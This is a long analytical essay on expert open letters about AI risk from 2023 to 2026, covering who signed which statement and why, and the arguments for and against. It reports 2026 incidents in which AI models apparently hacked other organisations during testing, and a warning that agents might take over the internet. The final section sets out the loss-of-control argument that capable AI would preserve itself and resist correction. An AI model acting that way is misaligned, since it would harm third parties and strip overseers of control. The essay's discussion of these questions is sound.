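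No company paused. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had founded an AI company by then.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first work in FLI's note was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about language models. Its title refers to the idea that such a model strings words together based on how often they co-occur in its training data, without understanding them. On 31 March, Mitchell and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply objecting to FLI's use of the paper.

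The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems. It called for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and the prevention of exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted the statement's complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the pause letter's better recommendations, such as watermarking, which *Stochastic Parrots* had proposed in 2021.

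They objected partly because talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention to the machine and away from the people responsible for what it does. If a landlord's software rejects tenants because of their race, the landlord and the software company have done something wrong, and a regulator can fine them. Such talk also flatters the companies by suggesting that their products are powerful enough to take over the world.

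This is a good criticism of the letter's language, but it doesn't show that future systems will be easy to control. FLI pointed to its own work on the European Union's AI Act and other rules, and answered that concern about present harms doesn't exclude concern about future ones. That is logically true, but journalists and legislators have limited attention, and four researchers who had spent years on discrimination could reasonably fear losing it.

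The two sides also agreed on more than their tone suggests. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that both wanted more regulation and tools for tracing AI-generated material, and both worried about competition between companies and between countries.

### The AAAI presidents' letter

In April 2023, 19 current, past and incoming presidents of AAAI published a letter offering what they called "a balanced perspective". Every living president appears to have signed, since the only terms missing from the list of signatories on AAAI's website are those of presidents who had died, such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. Seven of the 19 had sat on the 2009 panel, including its co-chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman.

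The presidents began with benefits, from cancer screening to the structures of proteins. They then named five concerns: AI systems might make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, empower "bad actors with new tools" and affect jobs. They did not mention a pause, extinction, loss of control or FLI's letter. Tom Dietterich and Horvitz had discussed superintelligence in their 2015 statement, so the letter they signed in 2023 covers less about long-term risk.

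"Bad actors with new tools" could mean anything from a teenager forging a school report to a terrorist designing a pathogen. Horvitz had probably thought about the more serious kinds of misuse. He had studied an early version of GPT-4 since August 2022, and *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) listed biosecurity among the recognised risks of AI. It did not list loss of control either.

The presidents wanted governments to fund university research on large models, encourage good risk assessment, regulate applications and stop criminal uses. They wanted companies to give academics access to their models and to be open about their work on safety and fairness. They also encouraged AAAI to expand its own work on safety and ethics, including the longer-term effects of AI. Most of the signatories were academics and would have gained from some of these measures, but outsiders need access to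 a model to test a company's claims about it.

Their request to "insightfully regulate applications" was their main substantive difference from FLI, which wanted oversight of training itself. A regulator of applications would test software that a hospital wanted to use for reading scans, but would have no say over a company training a much larger general model until somebody put the model to a regulated use. If the danger comes from what people do with AI, this approach should catch most of it, but the regulator would act too late if a model can cause damage before its release. That possibility was speculative in 2023 but is less so now. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported Anthropic's disclosure that three of its models, one of them an internal research model, had carried out hacking on their own.

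The presidents wrote as individuals who had led AAAI, and stated that their views did not necessarily reflect those of their institutions. AAAI's members did not vote on the text. Apparently all the living presidents signed, so the organisers can't be accused of picking only those who agreed with them. But a text that 19 people with different views will all sign is likely to leave out whatever they disagree about, including, in this case, the pause.

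### Selman's two signatures

Selman signed both letters. FLI listed him near the top of its signatories as a past president of AAAI, and a few weeks later he signed the AAAI presidents' letter. The signatories therefore did not form two separate camps.

Selman's support for a pause was consistent with the presidents' letter, which does not argue against one. A person can want companies to stop training larger models for six months and also want universities to have access to the existing ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman*, an undated profile page, quotes him as saying that nobody can fully understand the future path of AI and that researchers should therefore guard against "potential existential risks". This view is more cautious than his remarks in 2015. It explains why he wanted research but not why he supported a pause. Struckman and Kupiec found that many signatories had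 their own reasons.

His case also limits what anyone can conclude about the other 18 presidents. None of them appears on FLI's list of prominent signatories, which suggests that most did not support the pause letter. But their reasons could have ranged from thinking a pause was dangerous to thinking it was futile, and the letter they did sign doesn't show which reasons they had.

In June 2023 the executive committee of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where "Stochastic Parrots" had appeared, issued a statement calling for policy based on existing research into the harms of AI. Its signatories also came from both sides of the supposed divide. FAccT lists Gebru and Dietterich, along with three people who had signed the pause letter, Vincent Conitzer, Andrew Critch and Roman Yampolskiy. The statement refers to harms from AI systems "of all levels of complexity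 and capability", which people worried about hiring software and people worried about superintelligence could both accept.

### The BCS letter

BCS, Britain's chartered institute for computing, disagreed with FLI much more openly. It began inviting signatures on 7 June 2023, about a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. It published its letter in July to counter what it called "AI doom". By then more than 1,370 people had signed. Most were based in Britain, according to Taylor (2023), *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*.

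The letter is three sentences long and begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". The signatories then predict that AI will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about it, and the rest is about Britain's chance to lead in setting professional standards. BCS gave no argument in the text for the opening claim, and the signatories did not explain why bad decisions about AI could never threaten humanity.

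People may have signed for reasons other than that opening claim. BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* said that signatories agreed the UK could help lead and implement international standards. This explanation left out the denial of an existential threat, which appeared in the letter below it. A software engineer who cared about professional standards and had no opinion on extinction could easily have signed. Yet Rashik Parmar, the head of BCS, said the letter showed that "the tech community" did not believe in a nightmare of "evil robot overlords". The 1,370 signatories included a philosopher, a journalist and people in healthcare, and BCS alone has tens of thousands of members, so the signatures could not show what the technology community believed.

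BCS did offer an argument against a pause in a separate paper, in which a group of its fellows wrote that some countries and organisations would ignore a pause and that bad actors would gain an advantage. FLI replied that very few developers could train such large models and that six months was too short for others to catch up. FLI had the stronger argument about a six-month pause. The objection would be much harder to answer if the pause lasted years, and FLI itself said that its other proposals would take longer than six months.

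Even these two letters are less opposed than they look. Someone who signed FLI's letter because they were worried about misinformation, and who thought the risk of extinction was absurd, could also have signed the BCS letter.

### Who could sign, and what happened to dissent

| Text, 2023 | Who could sign | Signatories | Pause | Threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, March | Anyone | 31,810 | Requested | Warns of lost control |
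| "Stochastic Parrots" authors' reply, March | The paper's listed authors | 4 | Disputes FLI's reasons | Calls the focus a distraction |
| AAAI presidents' letter, April | Current, past and incoming presidents | 19 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FAccT statement, June | Executive committee and community members | More than 250 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| BCS letter, July | Supporters, including non-members | More than 1,370 | Not mentioned, though BCS opposed it | Denied |

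None of the conveners recorded how many people declined to sign. FLI acknowledged that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent" and thought full consensus impossible, but its list had no place for signatories to state their reservations. An AAAI member who wanted a pause, or who thought even the presidents' mild letter alarmist, had no formal way to say so. BCS published names only with the signatories' consent, which protected their privacy but kept outsiders from checking the whole list.

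FAccT distinguished its official position from individual support most clearly. Its five-member executive committee signed as a body, and members of the community added their names separately. But like the others, FAccT did not record the members who disagreed.

### Formal positions since 2023

AAAI does not appear to have taken a formal position on catastrophic risk since the presidents' letter. Its 2025 panel spoke only for the panel's own members.

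The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a much larger society, issued a stronger warning than anything in the AAAI presidents' letter. On 27 June 2023, its technology policy council and its American and European policy committees published principles for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) reproduces their warning that such systems could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of avoiding it "likely will not suffice". However, the introduction to the principles does not define "catastrophic", and the four principles written for generative AI deal with limits on use, ownership, control of personal data and correctability. The theft of millions of medical records would be catastrophic in the ordinary sense, so the word does not commit ACM to a view on extinction.

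The principles also came from committees, not from a vote of ACM's members, though ACM has consulted its members on other matters. According to its *Key Issues and Resources*, it spent three years consulting its 100,000 members on its code of ethics. A consultation of that length on the pause letter would have ended in 2026, long after the question of whether to train anything stronger than GPT-4 had become outdated.

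The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, wrote in *On AI and Existential Risk* in October 2023 that arguments about existential risk should not detract from work on existing risks or crowd out the opportunities. This is a position on priorities, which someone could hold whether they thought the risk of extinction was one in a million or one in ten.

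When the call to slow down returned in 2026, it came largely from inside AI companies. Of the employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by late July, 267 stayed anonymous, and in September Veiga reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the industry needed to slow down. AAAI or ACM could have asked its members in a secret ballot whether they supported a slowdown. That would have protected people who feared their employers and also counted those who were opposed.

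## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, about two months after the pause letter. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." None of the major joint statements before it had mentioned extinction by name.

### What signing it meant

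Anyone who signed the statement sincerely had to believe that AI could cause human extinction, that people could make this less likely, and that doing so deserved the world's attention. They did not have to accept any particular probability or date, any account of how AI would kill everyone, or any policy. The statement also does not specify who should act.

The statement gives no probability, so people with very different estimates of the risk can sign it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that AI will kill all eight billion people this century. The expected loss is eight million lives, slightly more than the roughly seven million deaths that governments have officially attributed to COVID-19, so she could reasonably rank the danger with pandemics. A colleague who puts the chance at 50%, 500 times higher, would find that ranking far too mild but would probably sign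 anyway, and the list of names would not show how much they differ.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about priority, so a signatory does not have to think that AI is as likely to kill everyone as two countries are to fight a nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety blurred this in the headline of its press release, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Epidemiologists can study centuries of pandemics, and physicists know what a warhead does to a city, but in 2023 nobody had comparable evidence about AI. However, most pandemics leave nearly everyone alive, so extinction from AI could be far less likely than a pandemic and still deserve the same priority.

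The CAIS statement was short and plainly worded, but at least one careful reader signed it without believing what it said. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, wrote on his blog after signing that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction. He had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not to the word "extinction".

Experts also disagreed about what kind of danger the signatories had in mind. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collects comments from ten British academics. Oscar Mendez Maldonado of the University of Surrey thought the document was mainly about people misusing AI and much less about AI taking over. He seems to have drawn on the examples of risks elsewhere on CAIS's website. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath complained, correctly, that the one-sentence statement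 itself gave no indication of any scenario that could kill eight billion people.

### Who wrote it, and why it is so short

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed using a single sentence instead of a longer letter to win broader agreement, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has acknowledged that the idea was his. Several accounts also credit him with the statement itself, but CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* describes it as written by CAIS. Krueger signed the statement. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that supports an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on AI development, a position that goes much further than the statement.

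Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, gave two reasons for keeping the statement short. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about specific risks or remedies, and thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. He also told *Fortune* that people might object to small details in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The second reason is a sensible lesson from the pause letter, whose signatories included people who disagreed with most of it. But leaving out the details also meant losing what experts' objections to them would have shown about their beliefs.

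CAIS openly wanted to change what people felt able to say. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". The launch announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people regard as respectable. According to Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Hendrycks told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

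DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the explanatory preamble is more than twice as long as the statement. The preamble is also more cautious. In it, CAIS describes the signatories as people who take "some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously", a description Schneier could easily have accepted.

CAIS first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Roose wrote that it then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. After the launch, anyone could apply through a form on the website, and CAIS sent a verification email before adding a name. CAIS seems to have avoided the false signatures that embarrassed FLI in March. Starting with Hinton was a good way to build a coalition, because a nervous employee who saw his name at the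 top had less to fear from signing, but that influence also made the signatures a poor sample of opinion.

### The signatories

More than 350 people had signed the statement by its launch, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Few people from these companies had signed the pause letter. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer observed that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance, though it no longer called for a pause.

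Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, signed the statement. The third, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta at the time, did not, and neither did Meta's leaders. Meyer wrote that "no one from Meta" had signed, but the Center for AI Safety later listed two Meta employees as signatories, a research scientist and a director of marketing science.

CAIS sorts signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", but the labels are rough. A marketing director is listed as an AI Scientist. The notable figures include an Apollo astronaut, a former prime minister of Nepal, the musician Grimes and a professor of art, but also Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades writing about AI risk. Counting the AI researchers who signed would require checking the names one by one.

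The list does have an international breadth that earlier statements lacked. In 2017, the Asilomar participants had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. CAIS's signatories came from more than two dozen countries. They included professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as well as the chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence.

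CAIS has not said how many people it invited to sign, so nobody can calculate what share of them did. For example, 350 signatures would be 88% of 400 invitations but only 7% of 5,000. CAIS may not know the number either, since employees passed the text around inside their companies. Even a complete mailing list would not show how many people agreed, because some may have agreed without signing. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds, whether or not he signed, expressed a view fairly close to the statement. He thought AGI was not imminent, but told the Science Media Centre that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now", and compared this with planning for disease and nuclear war.

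### Members of the 2009 panel

The chairs of the 2008–2009 AAAI panel had reported overall scepticism, but at least six of its 25 members later signed the extinction statement: the two co-chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, along with Alan Mackworth, David McAllester, Sheila McIlraith and Michael Wellman. Another member, David Waltz, had died in 2012, so the signatories made up at least a quarter of the surviving members.

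McAllester's signature is the least surprising, since he had told Lance Fortnow in 2009 that he expected AI systems to build better versions of themselves. The chairs' signatures are more surprising. In 2009 they had relayed advice to reassure the public about radical outcomes, and in 2023 they asked the world to make reducing the risk of extinction a priority. Their public advice had almost reversed, but they could have given both messages without changing their estimates of the risk, because a danger with one chance in 1,000 is unlikely and may still deserve a great deal of work.

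Horvitz, Selman and Mackworth, all former presidents of AAAI, also signed the AAAI presidents' letter of April 2023. That letter did not mention extinction, though Horvitz evidently thought it worth mentioning, since he signed the extinction statement. The three men's signatures on both texts are further evidence that the omission of a subject from a group letter is a poor guide to what its signatories think about it.

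The signatories also included people from both camps that the 2009 chairs had described as extreme. Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to machines surpassing people, signed, as did Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, who feared it. Moshe Vardi, who had signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line, signed this statement too. Drafting a sentence that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Horvitz could all sign was a real achievement, but they would disagree about nearly everything beyond it.

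### The evidence CAIS offered

The sentence cites no sources, and its supporters made their case elsewhere. CAIS's website divided the risks of AI into eight categories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), these included chemical weapons designed with AI, personalised disinformation, complete dependence on machines, and artificial minds that evolve beyond human control. Hendrycks gave CBS a similar list, which Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2023) reported as including biological weapons deadlier than any natural pandemic and a dependence on AI that would make it hard to shut down.

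Most of these are ways for AI to do serious harm, but only some could plausibly kill everyone. A biological weapon might, if it spread widely enough and almost nobody could survive it. Disinformation could do so only by causing something else, such as a nuclear war. CAIS did not estimate the probability of any of the steps.

CAIS relied on analogies in its press release. Hendrycks said that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He also compared the moment with the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. These analogies support preparing early if the danger is real, but they give little evidence about whether it is. CAIS also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future, which is evidence about public fear.

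The Center for AI Safety published a fuller case in its newsletter a week later. In one argument, it used the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread better than others. The Center applied these to the programs that choose what people see on social media. Companies try different versions, then keep and build on the ones that hold users' attention, so the apps become more addictive over time. The Center argued that competition will likewise favour AI systems that replace human workers, and that systems that protect themselves and seek power will have an advantage in spreading.

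The first half of this argument is convincing, because companies plainly want to automate work. The second half depends on who does the selecting. Farmers have bred tamer cattle over thousands of years because they decide which animals reproduce. If companies keep deciding which AI systems to copy, and customers dislike disobedient ones, selection could make the systems safer. The conclusion follows only if people lose the power to choose or use it badly, and the analogy with evolution does not show that they will.

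CAIS also argued from the speed of progress. In its newsletter, it estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ in thirty years (roughly 10⁹ seconds). Google had used about as many operations to train PaLM, its largest language model. CAIS also estimated that the brain has about 1,000 times as many connections as the largest AI systems. (The newsletter listed those systems as having "hundreds of millions of parameters", which must be a slip for hundreds of billions, or the ratio would be wrong.) CAIS acknowledged that matching the brain would not guarantee any new ability. It also cited early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, including a study in which programmers with an AI assistant finished tasks 55% faster.

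All this was a fair reason in 2023 to take rapid progress seriously. But someone could accept every number and still think people would keep very capable AI under control, and CAIS offered much less on that question.

### The objections

Many critics thought the statement would distract people from harms that were already happening. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that looking for risks that might never exist drew attention away from inaccurate and prejudiced AI systems in policing, justice and job interviews. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that company heads preferred to talk about extinction to avoid facing issues such as the erosion of democracy. Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", tweeted that people should worry about the "real harms" that companies were doing and not about Skynet, the murderous computer system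 in the *Terminator* films.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) replied that its page began by acknowledging many important and urgent risks, and that different risks share some solutions. It endorsed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry: making developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause, and ensuring that people can override an AI system's decisions. The second proposal would help with both a biased hiring program and a system that is slipping out of control. Liability is less useful against extinction, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue it. The two camps could support some of the same policies, though probably not the most expensive ones.

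The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the statement, though he had as much reason as anyone to fear losing public attention to a rival cause. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and was always hopeful that people might deal with one of these challenges in time.

Other critics asked who benefited from the statement. Meyer thought its lack of detail suited company heads, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, had similarly written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. Some also suspected that calls for regulation were self-interested. Altman had told the US Senate in May that governments should regulate AI, and he supported licences for companies that make the most advanced models.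 A large company can more easily afford the lawyers to obtain a licence than a start-up can. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the media campaign was linked to these calls, and the *Los Angeles Times* noted that Facebook had once asked for regulation and then gained a say in it. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College, who took the extinction risk very seriously, also told people to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading".

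These motives could explain why Altman signed, but they don't explain most of the list well. More than 100 professors of AI had signed by the launch, and Hinton had just given up his job at Google. Some signatories had interests other than keeping out start-ups. Some of the professors worked on AI safety and would benefit from more funding for it, and at least five signatories worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded CAIS. Suspicion about the three company heads' motives is a reason to give their signatures less weight, but it does not settle whether AI is dangerous, because a company can benefit from a claim that is true.

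The remaining objection was that the whole subject was speculative. Sharkey said there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called the idea of a superintelligent AI threatening humanity a familiar film plot and said that AI systems "do what they are programmed to do". Cohn pointed out that language models could not reliably make complex plans and that people still set the goals of AI systems, which he considered a strong safeguard. Cristianini did not rule out extinction but thought anyone who saw a specific path to it should explain it.

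Thomas answered by asking people to imagine a large number of superintelligent aliens with access to the internet. He argued that it is prudent to treat them as a threat unless someone can prove that they couldn't find a way to eliminate humanity. This puts too much of the burden of proof on sceptics, since nobody can prove that most imaginable disasters are impossible. But the thought experiment does help with Cristianini's complaint. A weak chess player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without predicting the moves, and people might likewise be right to fear a much more capable system before anyone can describe how it would defeat them. The sceptic's best response is to doubt that anyone will build such a system, or that it would act against humanity.

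Sharkey had a strong case in 2023 if "evidence" meant observed behaviour. Aitken's and Cohn's reassurances have held up less well. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during testing, and Veiga reported that Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations, although people had switched off some of the safeguards in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, and the incidents came nowhere near causing extinction.

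### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence. It is almost as short as the CAIS sentence, but its signatories call for a specific measure, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift the ban only after there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

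SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) is misleadingly titled. The proposed ban covers superintelligence rather than AGI. Superintelligence would far exceed the best human experts, so someone could support the ban and still want companies to build AGI, if they thought it possible to stop there.

FLI did not define "broad scientific consensus", and whether one existed could depend heavily on how it was measured. Under FLI's own Asilomar threshold of 90%, just over a tenth of the experts could keep the ban in force forever. Under a simple majority, the ban might end after one unusual conference. Whoever chose the experts would have a great deal of power under either rule. FLI had at least measured public opinion. In its survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted developers of superhuman AI to stop, either until it was proved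 safe or permanently. That figure combines two groups who want rather different laws.

Hinton and Bengio signed both this statement and the one in 2023. According to SiliconANGLE, the other signatories included four more Nobel laureates, dozens of professors, half a dozen former members of the US Congress, the businessman Richard Branson, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. He had signed the pause letter but was not on the CAIS list at its launch. Wozniak therefore signed both texts that made demands but apparently not the CAIS statement, which made none, so supporters of the stronger statements are not simply a subset of those who signed the weakest.

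The heads of the three companies do not appear to have signed the 2025 statement, although all three had agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. More than 40 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 CAIS statement, whereas SiliconANGLE mentioned only two employees of those companies among the 2025 statement's signatories at its launch. The comparison is rough because the CAIS list had longer to grow, but the difference is very large.

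The simplest explanation is that the 2023 sentence required nothing of the companies, while a ban would have stopped the work that some of them existed to do. But a person might also decline because they think that no government could enforce a ban, or that superintelligence would be worth the risk if careful people built it. Some employees may have agreed with the ban but feared for their jobs. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, supports this last possibility a little. It asked for less than a ban and let people stay anonymous, and far more employees signed it. John Schulman and Leo Gao, who both commented publicly on that statement, had signed the CAIS sentence in 2023.

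### The warnings of September 2026

The next warnings came from individuals. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September 2026. In a post on X, he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

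Resignations of this kind were fairly common by then, but it was more unusual for current Anthropic employees to agree publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, confirmed that staff believed AI could kill all humans, and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

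*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Veiga reported that Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

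| Warning | What might happen | How likely | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS statement, 2023 | Human extinction | Not given | Not given |
| Coxon, 2026 | AI kills everyone | "Could" | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within a decade |
| Christiano, 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | "Very near term" |
| Amodei, 2026 | AI agents take over the internet | "Might" | Six months to a year |

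Hubinger, Christiano and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement. Three years later, each supplied some of the detail it had left out, but they described different events. People could lose control of the internet and then regain it, or permanently lose control of AI without going extinct. Speaking individually made it easier to be specific, since Hubinger did not need 350 people to accept his 10% figure.

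The disadvantage is that nobody counted the people who disagreed. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks made claims about what AI developers in general believe, and Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. They were well placed to know, but people who work on safety mostly talk to each other. An AI company could check Marks's claim by polling its staff anonymously and publishing the results by seniority.

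The old suspicion that such warnings were marketing also returned. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. The suspicion is hard to apply to Coxon, who told Axios that he had left two months before he would have received his shares, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. It is more plausible for company heads, though calling for a slowdown is an unusual way to attract investors. Their companies' actions were mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the hacking incidents, but OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

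Marks attributed this to commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. In its 2023 newsletter, CAIS had compared AI companies to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Even a selfish person should walk carefully, since anyone who breaks the ice will drown. But someone who expects the others to run may decide that the ice will break anyway and that they might as well reach the treasure first. Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning in roughly this way. That reasoning would also explain how Amodei could agree about extinction risk in 2023, apparently stay off FLI's list in 2025, and ask in 2026 for a slowdown that also applied to his competitors.

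People outside the companies were divided. Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts took a position in between, arguing that the incidents on record were a reason for tighter oversight but not for panic. Someone could accept that advice whether they believed Hubinger's estimate or thought it a hundred times too high.

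## The AAAI panel of 2025

After the extinction statement of 2023, AAAI commissioned a panel, as it had in 2008. Francesca Rossi of IBM announced the results at the society's annual conference in Philadelphia. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) described her as AAAI's outgoing president. AAAI published the panel's report in March 2025. It has 17 chapters, on subjects from computer hardware to geopolitics, and discusses long-term risk mainly in the chapters on AGI and on ethics and safety.

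### How Rossi assembled the panel

Rossi wrote in AAAI that she had selected "a very diverse group" of 24 experienced researchers. Meredith Ellison, AAAI's executive director, said in Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that she and Rossi discussed possible topics and members, then worked with the group to settle the topics and find more experts. Fifteen outside contributors helped with particular chapters. The whole panel spoke monthly until spring 2025, and smaller teams held extra calls about their own chapters.

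Ellison, asked why AAAI had acted when it did, said that AI was "again a hot topic in the media", which made it a good time to show how much research remained. This reason for holding a study is also a conclusion, and one that suits a society of researchers. She was speaking a year after publication, so she may have been describing the result more than the original plan. But Horvitz had also hinted at the answer he expected when he mentioned "myths" in his 2008 instructions.

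Most of the members worked at universities, and a few at companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Sony. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an employer. The panel therefore lacked the people who knew most about the next generation of models, though those people would also have had the most money at stake. Peter Norvig of Google, Besmira Nushi of Microsoft and Yoshua Bengio contributed to the AGI chapter from outside the panel.

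Seven members had also served on the 2008–2009 panel: Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Bart Selman, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe. They disagreed about long-term risk. Horvitz, Mackworth and Selman had signed the extinction statement in 2023, while Etzioni had argued for years that such fears were overblown. The addition of Stuart Russell mattered more than this overlap, because nobody known for arguing that people might lose control of AI had sat on the first panel. Rossi gave Russell half of the chapter on the subject.

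### Why researchers had avoided the subject

Russell co-chaired that chapter with Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Both had signed the pause letter. They began by explaining why AI researchers had said so little about the distant future. The field had gone through several "winters", when interest and funding collapsed because researchers had promised too much. Before deep learning took off, even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed how statistical their work was. Conitzer and Russell wrote that researchers learned not to speculate, and that philosophers such as Nick Bostrom speculated instead.

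They cited only a 2016 magazine article by Conitzer here, so this is closer to testimony than to history. It is plausible, though, and it affects how to read the earlier statements. If researchers kept quiet about superintelligence because the subject was embarrassing, their silence was poor evidence that they thought the danger was small.

The habit seems to have restrained warnings more than reassurances. In 2009 the panel's chairs told the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and in 2016 Stanford's study panel doubted that a race of superhuman robots was possible. Those were also speculations about the distant future, but they did not sound like over-promising. Mackworth, who served on the committee that commissioned the Stanford study, chaired the 2025 chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies. It contains a very different judgement, that there seem to be "no intrinsic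 obstacles" to building such systems with human-level performance "or beyond".

Conitzer and Russell also thought events had made some of the old speculation practical. One example was a method from Anthropic in which developers steer a model with plain English sentences, including one that asks for the response closest to what a peaceful, ethical and wise person such as Gandhi might say. They wrote that most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. But they also wrote that current methods of this kind tend to be "extremely brittle" and that there was serious doubt that any of them was the right approach.

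### The argument for loss of control

The chapter argues that people could lose control of AI, an argument the 2009 interim report did not examine. Conitzer and Russell started with Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people should "expect the machines to take control" once they became more capable than their makers. They then gave the reasoning in three steps.

The first step is that objectives are hard to specify correctly. They called this the King Midas problem, after the king in the Greek myth who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. The second is that very capable systems would therefore probably pursue objectives that differ from what people want. The third is that a system with almost any objective would have reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, so it would resist correction, and people would be unable to stop it.

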